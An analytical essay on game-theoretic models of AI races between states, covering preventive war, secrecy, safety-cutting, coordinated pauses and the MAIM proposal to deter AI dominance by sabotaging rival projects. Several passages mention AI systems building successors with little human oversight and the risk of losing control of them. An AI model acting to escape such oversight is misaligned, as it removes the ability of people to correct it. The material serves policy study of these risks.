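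When two states can arm in secret, neither can predict exactly how many weapons the other will buy. If they could, they would always reach a deal that reflected their strength, and neither would need to use its weapons. But either state could then secretly buy fewer and save the money, because its rival would still offer terms based on the number it expected. Both states know this, so each keeps the other guessing, and sometimes one demands more than the other is willing to give. This creates a risk of war, even though war would harm both.

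A government deciding how much compute to give its military researchers is in a similar position. A rival can estimate how many chips the government has but not how it uses them. Judging by the model, this uncertainty will not disappear just because both governments dislike its consequences.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), study a state that can shift the balance of power by arming. If its rival can see the programme and would rather fight than let it succeed, the state has no reason to start, since the rival would attack before the weapons were ready. But if the rival might miss the programme, the state may try to build in secret, and the rival may then attack without proof that a programme exists. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as an example.

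A simple game with invented numbers shows how this works. The builder gives up 2 to run a programme and gains 20 if it succeeds, in which case the rival loses 60. The rival can stop the programme by attacking at any time before it succeeds, but an attack leaves the rival 30 worse off and the builder 10 worse off.

| Chance that the rival detects a programme | Chance that the state builds | Chance that the rival attacks after seeing nothing | Overall chance of war | Share of attacks on a state that was building nothing |
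|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 50% | 67% | 60% | 73% | 27% |
| 20% | 56% | 86% | 87% | 44% |

In the game, if the chance of detection is above 60 per cent, the state does not build and the rival has no reason to attack. With poorer detection, war becomes likely and more of the attacks are mistakes. But if the rival's losses from attacking exceeded 60, it would never attack and the state could build safely. Rivals that cannot assess each other's AI therefore have to rely mainly on the prospect of such losses to prevent war.

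### Acting on noisy signals

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe added time to the problem in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can invest in nuclear weapons while another cannot fully observe its efforts and progress. When the programme seems far from success, the observer can wait. Preventive war becomes attractive once the observer believes the programme is close to succeeding. Because its information is imperfect, the observer may attack a programme that has stalled, or wait too long to stop one that has almost succeeded.

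Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is close to success. An alarming intelligence report is 80 per cent likely if the rival is close and 20 per cent likely if it is not. One such report raises the observer's estimate to 31 per cent, and a second independent report raises it to 64 per cent. With the losses assumed in the previous game, attacking is worthwhile when the estimate is above 50 per cent, so the observer attacks after the second report. In 36 per cent of such cases, the rival will not have been close to success. If both reports came from the same defector, the second should not have changed the observer's estimate.

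It is harder to say when a country is "close" to superintelligence than when it is close to a nuclear bomb. A nuclear programme has to produce enough fissile material, but experts do not agree on what would count as the last step before superintelligence. The speed of progress also determines whether a rival has time to act. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China will probably have time to notice and respond if the final advance takes months or years, but that an unexpected jump could catch it unawares. A sudden jump might therefore avert a preventive war because no rival saw it coming. But if governments expect such jumps, they may attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

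### Fear of being attacked first

In the models of Debs and Monteiro and of Bas and Coe, only one side considers a preventive attack. In a real crisis, both sides might consider one, and each might suspect the other of doing so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and his story of an armed homeowner and a burglar shows how this fear can lead to a fight that neither wants.

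This fear adds to W. Suppose A would lose 100 if B struck first. If A has no other reason to attack, it attacks only when it thinks the chance of such a strike is above about 35 per cent. But if A already expects to lose 25 by letting B's AI programme continue, it attacks when it thinks the chance is just above 10 per cent. B can make the same calculation, and knowing that A has a motive for preventive war gives B more reason to strike first.

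Warning systems only partly solve this problem. Schelling pointed out that a government quick to act on doubtful warnings is less likely to be surprised but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival then has to worry about those false alarms too.

However, a first strike removes the danger only if it removes the rival's means of attack. Destroying China's data centres would leave its missiles intact. The fear should therefore be strongest for weapons that a first strike could disable, such as a cyberattack system that runs in only a few places.

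RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* builds a series of models of the race towards AGI and finds that adding the option of striking first makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the models also include growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack an American superintelligence project before it is finished. They accept that full-scale American retaliation would be as bad for China as losing the race. But China might judge that it could keep a limited cyber or conventional attack from becoming a larger war.

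They see only three ways the United States could race without a significant risk of such a war, and find problems with all of them. China might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then the United States has no rival to race against. The United States could hide its progress, but the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expects to win the race itself. That would require a contest so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

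On this argument, successfully hiding AI research could make war more likely. If Chinese spies can steal American research, China can keep up and the American lead disappears, but China has more reason to attack if they cannot.

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if it trusts the other. Their example values mutual restraint at 10 for each state and a mutual race at 1. The printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. The argument works only if those two numbers are swapped. A state should then hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival will race.

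This large margin depends on the illustrative numbers. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead, which the United States considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Reliable evidence of Chinese restraint could change that decision.

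### Fearon's doubts about a decisive lead

Three decades after explaining why a large shift in power can cause war, Fearon argued that AI is unlikely to produce such a shift between nuclear powers. He makes the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and means it to cover superintelligence as well as AGI.

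A state could escape the threat of nuclear retaliation only with a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand, so even an extremely capable AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. If missile defences improved greatly, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the defender's country.

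Fearon uses North Korea to show how little nuclear deterrence depends on other kinds of power. Its economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, where size and strength matter most. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

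If Fearon is right, an AI lead would not let A take everything from B, unlike in the earlier example, because B would still have its nuclear weapons. W would therefore be much smaller and an attack harder to justify. Fearon considers a decisive weapon or a sudden change in the global balance too unlikely to warrant intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks.

Fearon also calls one kind of uncertainty a possible "mild force for peace". If both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own systems will work during a complex operation. But if only one side could do this, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least for a while.

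He thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one look more promising, and he sees more danger in the two sides' fear of each other during an intense crisis. He also accepts that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that efforts to restore nuclear deterrence could create new dangers. A government might therefore expect serious losses from falling behind even if it did not expect to be conquered.

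Fearon's argument is strong because it depends only on a realistic chance that a few warheads will survive and reach their targets, whereas an attacker with a supposedly decisive lead would need almost everything to go right. Katzke and Futerman do not really contradict him, since they accept the decisive lead only for the sake of argument. But leaders might believe in such a lead even if Fearon is right.

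### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can actually do. He considers preventive attack the path to war most closely connected with the AI race. The attacker could be the state that is behind or one that already has AGI and wants to keep its advantage. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of advanced AI as well as to deny them to rivals.

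Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the main danger comes from a long period before AGI when neither side knows where the other stands. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would give both sides consistent expectations. Debs and Monteiro's models support transparency, but a faster race without transparency would leave each side less time to correct a mistake about the other.

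RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether the United States and China might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow each other's AI progress. RAND uses it to study when competitors would take such action, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It presents the results of early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Researchers can use them to identify possible causes of conflict to investigate, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

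In a separate RAND exercise, participants considered how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits Karl Mueller's view that beliefs drive behaviour. It also suggests that such beliefs could leave less time to check the intelligence.

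In an older game, teams play governments such as the United States and China, along with other participants in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Katzke and Futerman describe the same game as regularly producing direct conflict. But players do not suffer the consequences of a war, and a game about an AI race encourages them to treat that race as decisive.

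### Why leaders might still wait

History gives some reason to doubt that leaders would act on the logic of preventive war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and even approached Moscow about working together, but did not attack.

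States have struck when the target was less able to retaliate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. An attack on American or Chinese AI facilities would be much more dangerous, so the restraint of the 1940s and 1960s is a better comparison. But there are few such cases, and none involved a technology that leaders expected to overturn nuclear deterrence.

An attacker might also doubt that it could succeed. Karl Mueller points out that crippling America's large AI industry with missiles or bombs would take far more than a few small strikes. Even if the attacker destroyed several data centres, engineers could run copies of the models elsewhere, and the victim would have a new reason to rebuild quickly. A delay is worth less to the attacker than the lasting success the simple formula assumes.

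A lead also might not last. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will probably spread across borders and other states will keep up. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. If a government with this view expected to lose 20 rather than 60 by waiting, it would need a 73 per cent chance of success to attack, well above the 59 per cent for the unknown rival. Such a government would have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them.

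Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, or that AGI would bring a decisive lead at all. Karl Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. This will be hard because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to attract investment. His co-author David Frelinger warns in RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026) that because the race is all about expectations, it creates many opportunities for misunderstanding.

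These reasons for waiting apply most strongly to open war. A government may have so little to lose from a covert attack that it tries one even when success is unlikely, and Karl Mueller warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one.

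## Does hidden progress make the race faster or more dangerous?

A race to superintelligence could end badly for both sides even if neither attacks, because a state in a hurry may skip safety work and lose control of the system it builds. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have modelled this danger, and several ask how it changes when rivals cannot see each other's progress.

### The case for not knowing

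*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that teams racing to build the first powerful AI can take more risks when they know where everyone stands. In its model, each team draws a random capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.9 has a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins every team.

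A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three cases. When capabilities are unknown, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When they are private, each team knows only its own, and when they are public, every team knows them all. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The wider the range of capabilities, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

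| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Risk of disaster: unknown | Risk of disaster: private | Risk of disaster: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the private case, a team cuts corners when it knows it is weak. Such a team usually loses to a stronger, more careful one, so it usually wins only if its rival is weak too. In the public case, teams cut corners whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong. When the range is wide, close contests are more common than contests between two weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous in the first two rows. The third row is an exception, where teams mind losing less and skill matters little.

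The unknown case is the safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers know much more now, although METR's wide range of results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests they still can't judge their own systems precisely.

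### How much is a small lead worth?

In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, therefore gave the weaker side a chance. They write about two states, A and B. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then

A's chance of winning = e^(m × k of A) ÷ (e^(m × k of A) + e^(m × k of B)).

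The number m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, the result is a coin toss. The larger m is, the more surely a small lead brings victory. A's payoff is

(A's chance of winning × A's safety) + (1 − enmity) × (B's chance of winning × B's safety).

Suppose the two states are equally capable and enmity is 1, so the second part of the payoff disappears. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning and a payoff of 0.50. If A then cut its safety to 0.7, it would be 0.3 ahead.

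| Decisiveness (m) | A's chance of winning after the cut | A's payoff after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.67 |

When m is 1, the added risk from the cut outweighs the gain in speed, so A stays safe. When m is 10, the cut raises A's payoff. But B can also cut its safety to 0.7, which makes the odds even again and leaves each state with a payoff of 0.35. Either could then gain by cutting further. At this level of decisiveness, the only equilibrium is for both to choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster and a payoff of 0.10 each, much worse than if both had stayed safe.

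In this model, public information leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut their precautions drastically if they discover they are close. In the extreme case where the higher score always wins and enmity is 1, a leader that knows it is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, while one that knows it is 1 ahead can choose full safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is very decisive (the switch comes at m = 6 in their simulation). In less decisive races, secrecy is more dangerous, which reverses the main warning drawn from the earlier model. As decisiveness falls from a high level, states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful, because cutting safety now adds less to their chance of winning. States that cannot observe each other's capabilities adjust more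 slowly.

It is hard to say how decisive a race for superintelligence would be. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect a race to be highly decisive when researchers understand the remaining steps, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their work on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. It then spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the hurry.

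A small lead may be fairly decisive if AI progress comes mostly from adding compute to known methods, but a state that is behind could still win if progress depends on unpredictable discoveries. The model also assumes a single prize. If leads in AI are brief, or if nuclear weapons would protect the loser as Fearon expects, enmity should be lower and both sides should take fewer risks.

Two of the historical comparisons concern secrecy. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, then hurried and launched its own four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But few of its neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known, so this is weak evidence that secrecy prevented a race.

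Both models probably understate the danger of secrecy. They assume that racers who cannot see each other's capabilities at least know the true range of possibilities. American analysts in the missile gap did not know this range and greatly overestimated their rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this kind of mistake leads a state to invest too much in speed. The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause one too, both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. That version seems closer to AI, since a laboratory could lose control of a system while it was still behind.

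### Noticing that a rival has stopped

In these models, everyone races and chooses only how carefully. But rivals could also stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both said that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In two papers, economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study why such a pause is difficult.

In the first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms improve their technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits.

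If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. At that point, a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and do the same.

This reasoning fails when a rival is slow to notice that a firm has stopped, because the firm meanwhile loses ground and the danger continues. In an example with invented numbers, each firm starts with a profit of 1 per period. In each period, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.4. Disaster occurs at a rate of 0.6 while any firm is developing, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.5.

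| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first | Value if both race forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 period | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 periods | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 periods | 0.86 | 1.0 |

Both firms would be twice as well off if they stopped together. But if firms take more than two periods on average to notice that a rival has stopped, a firm that expects its rival to race until it notices a stop does better by racing too. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and disaster is eventually certain. Stopping is also an equilibrium if each firm expects the other to stop.

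Faster detection rules out endless racing under fairly general conditions, but it creates a milder problem. Each firm wants the other to stop first, so both continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the time it takes to notice a stop, so when detection is already fast, halving that time should roughly halve the overshoot.

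They then suppose that each firm fears its rival may never stop racing. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring makes a firm more confident that others will soon notice if it stops. But it also means the firm loses little by continuing a little longer, until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop together, while a larger improvement makes stopping possible again.

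### Slowing down when progress is hidden

The second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), followed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. In its model, each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race and change it at any time, so a firm that stops can start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm that is racing. Disaster is possible only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means that both firms keep level with safety research.

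When the firms can see each other's progress, the result depends on how dangerous racing is. The two thresholds are

lower threshold = (1 − g) × (a − b) and upper threshold = (1 − g) × a,

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed, a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose g is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1. If racing brings disaster at a rate below 0.5 per period, the firms cannot keep up a lasting slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

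Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms that keep pace with it give up less speed. If g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Suppose the rate of disaster is 0.9 and firms discount the future at a rate of 3. For firms that start level, pacing is worth 0.400 each and racing only 0.345. They can sustain pacing in a deterrence equilibrium, without any weapons, if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other stops.

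The threat works only if the rival catches a cheater soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, when the rival first sees it. The next table applies their formula to the same numbers.

| Delay before the rival sees new progress | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 periods | 0.382 | 0.400 |
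| 0.6 periods | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 period | 0.410 | 0.400 |

With a delay of one period, a cheater builds a lead of half a unit of capability before its rival responds. The rival can then race but will never catch up, because both are going at full speed. The cheater's profits stay higher until a disaster occurs, so the rival's threat to race no longer deters it.

Hidden progress matters most when racing is moderately dangerous. If the risk is below the lower threshold, firms will not keep pacing even when they can see all of each other's progress. If it is above the upper threshold, firms can keep pacing despite any delay in seeing each other's progress, although Fudenberg and Koh find that with any delay, mutual racing is also an equilibrium. They conclude that firms could gain by committing to let outside evaluators follow their unreleased work.

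These models describe profit-seeking firms, and the idea that the results might apply to the United States and China appears only in footnotes. The basic problem of responding late to hidden progress should carry over to governments. But a government that suspects cheating may consider sabotage or preventive war as well as speeding up its own work. It might also care about its citizens' lives, not just its income. The firms in the second model ignore wider harm to society, and pacing would be easier if they took it into account.

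### Does fear of a shared disaster restrain anyone?

Losing control of a superintelligent system might ruin both sides, and fear of that could restrain rivals much as fear of retaliation did in the Cold War. Two papers from May 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether it would.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that this fear does not restrain rivals once they are racing. Suppose the first state to deploy artificial general intelligence wins a prize worth 30 and pays 10 to build the system. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, but otherwise it causes a disaster in which each state loses 100.

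- A state that deploys first gets 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −6.
- A state whose rival deploys first gets −0.2 × 100, or −20.

Deploying is the better option, even though the state expects to lose by it. If the disaster would instead cost 1,000, the payoffs fall to −186 and −200, but deploying is still better by 14. The expected cost of disaster is the same whoever deploys, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

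States deploy at an expected loss when the prize falls within a range that Tan calls the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the disaster causes a loss of 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when the loss is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without making any state more cautious. In Tan's nuclear comparison, a state that does not strike first survives. Only striking brings the losses of war, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

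In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. The 15 per cent is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. They calculate how much racing increases a state's chance of winning with the same kind of formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. They measure the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

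The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. When the cost lies between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

| Conditions | Both race if the cost of disaster is below | Both pause if the cost of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small leads nearly decisive (m = 10) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (m = 5) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
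| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize (m = 10) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

With winner-takes-all stakes and m at 10, the states can agree to pause if they think a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. That is not an extreme view of a disaster that might end civilisation. A state would have to fear disaster much more to pause whatever its rival does. The range between these two thresholds has two equilibria, like Schelling's table for vulnerable forces.

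### Why the two models disagree

The models differ over how much a state can reduce the danger by holding back. The value of its restraint in avoiding disaster is

(chance of disaster if it races − chance of disaster if it holds back) × cost of disaster.

In Tan's model, a developer faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it deploys its system, because a rival will deploy an equally dangerous one anyway. How bad the disaster would be therefore doesn't affect the developer's decision to deploy.

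For the equally capable states in the first row of the last table, holding back reduces the chance of disaster from 12 per cent to zero if the rival also pauses, but only from 15 to 12 per cent if the rival races. Holding back always reduces the risk, so if a disaster would be bad enough, avoiding that risk outweighs the prize. But the reduction is four times as large when the rival also pauses.

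The difference can also be negative, if a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Holding back then seems to increase the danger, and Tan calls the extra incentive to deploy a "saviour premium". Suppose a state gives itself an 80 per cent chance of deploying safely but its rival only 70 per cent. If disaster would mean a loss of 100, the state sees an extra benefit of 10 in going first, enough to cover the whole cost of building the system in the earlier example. The incentive to hurry grows with the state's fear of disaster. Opacity could encourage this reasoning, because a government that cannot inspect its rival's safety work may assume that the work is poor.

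Each model also leaves out an important possibility. Tan compares only deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. In the example, both states would do better if neither deployed, since each would get 0 rather than −6 or −20. Tan defends the omission on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Tan contrasts this with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins and in which cooperation can be stable if the danger is great enough.

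Roussel and colleagues' model makes pausing look too easy, because even if both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence and the full benefit of winning. Their pause is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. During a real moratorium, neither side would get that benefit, and neither could be sure that the extra time would remove all the danger.

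The two models may describe different stages of the same race. Tan's assumptions are more plausible just before a rival deploys, when it may be too late to change the rival's mind. Roussel and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible earlier, when the rival might still respond to restraint with restraint. Neither model includes uncertainty about the rival's progress, but opacity makes it harder to tell which model applies, because a state may not know how close its rival is to deploying.

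Roussel and colleagues believe governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They point to open letters from leading researchers, American opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. This is good evidence of public concern, but it is little help in judging how much risk American or Chinese leaders would accept to win. Tan notes that the race between the two countries sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster.

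### Being wrong about who is ahead

In the moratorium model, secrecy can also lead a state to misjudge its position and take a needless risk. One example uses the conditions in the first row of the last table, but with one state 0.3 ahead in capability and the harm from disaster set at 1. If the leading state knows it is ahead, it pauses, because it will probably win anyway. If it wrongly believes that the two are level, it races.

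Secrecy can also calm the state that is behind. Suppose disaster would mean a loss of 2. A state that knows it is 0.3 behind races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent. If it believes the two are level, it is willing to pause if it expects its rival to do the same. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier, and the example shows how that might happen. But secrecy's effects on an overconfident leader and a frightened one do not cancel out predictably, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy can increase the danger in less decisive races.

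Tan expects the value of information to change as the race goes on. Early on, a leader with reliable monitoring could learn that its rival is years from deploying anything, which would give the leader time for safety work. Near the end, the rival could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system. This part of the argument is informal because Tan does not add monitoring to the equations, but it agrees with the finding that rivals who know they are close take the greatest risks.

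Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the winner's gains. In the example with a prize of 30 and a loss of 100 from a disaster, the loser of the race would have to receive 40 per cent of the prize for both states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Sharing that much would remove much of the reason to race, but the loser could not enforce the promise, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

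## Could threats to sabotage AI projects create a stalemate?

A state that can't trust its rival's promises might rely instead on its ability to sabotage the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this form of deterrence in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance has less reason to make one. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents predicted that it would become the default once governments recognised the possibility.

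### Why a state would sabotage its rival

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that get around nuclear deterrence. They worry more about speed than about any particular weapon, because a state with far better AI could keep producing new weapons faster than others could respond. Its rivals would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or went wrong, since they could not rely on a promise to use this power peacefully and would also be in danger if the state lost control of its system.

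China trails the United States by only months, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion could quickly widen the gap enough for one country to dominate the other. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems would build their successors autonomously, rather than assist human researchers as they do today. If machines could do years of research in months, a rival that started slightly later might never catch up. People would also have little oversight of the work, so they could plausibly lose control of the AI systems.

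Rivals must also be able to stop such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but doing so would slow its research.

Sabotage would normally start small. The 2025 paper describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert interference through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis explains that each step gives the builder a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher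 one.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on rules for this contest before a crisis. Rivals would discuss which projects would provoke sabotage, explain the steps on the escalation ladder and accept inspections. Each side would deliberately leave its AI projects open to attack, because others might see very heavy protection as a drastic escalation. The 2025 paper also recommends building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

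### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM works differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's society | The project, at least at first |
| What must stay vulnerable | Both populations | Both sides' AI projects |
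| What must survive an attack | The retaliatory forces | The means of sabotage |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, although much of it would count as prevention, since the builder may not be about to attack anyone. They also hold MAIM to a lower standard than nuclear deterrence, which has had to last for generations. MAIM would only have to last for some years, until states could move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

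Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The nuclear balance was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would always be ready to strike first. The danger is greatest if each side's best sabotage tools are AI systems running in data centres that are themselves targets, because each side would then have a reason to use those systems before losing them.

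Mazarr and his RAND colleagues see another source of instability. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to block any later attack, so the threat of sabotage could encourage a state to speed up its project or hide it.

### False alarms

A government can sabotage the right project at the right time only if it knows what its rival is building. Satellites can find data centres, but they reveal little about new algorithms or unreleased models. Jason Ross Arnold adds in his AI Frontiers essay that a breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence agencies to confirm it. A rival of the United States would also have to watch at least a dozen laboratories that are developing frontier models, often at several sites. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its research too.

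False alarms can be common even when the warning system is fairly good. Suppose a government suspects 1,000 projects, of which 50 (5 per cent) are dangerous. Its analysts flag 80 per cent of the dangerous projects, or 40, and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, or 95. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, about 30 per cent, are dangerous.

In general, if b is the share of projects that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous projects that analysts flag and f the share of harmless ones that they flag,

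share of alarms that are true = bc ÷ (bc + (1 − b)f).

| Situation | Alarms that are true | Dangerous projects missed, out of 1,000 suspected |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 10 |
| Only 1% of projects are dangerous | 7% | 2 |
| Builders hide, so analysts flag only 40% of dangerous projects | 17% | 30 |
| Inspections cut the false alarms to 1% of harmless projects | 81% | 10 |
| The government waits for two independent alarms | 77% | 18 |

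Waiting for a second alarm prevents most mistaken attacks, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous projects that go unstopped. A fast intelligence recursion might also leave no time to wait.

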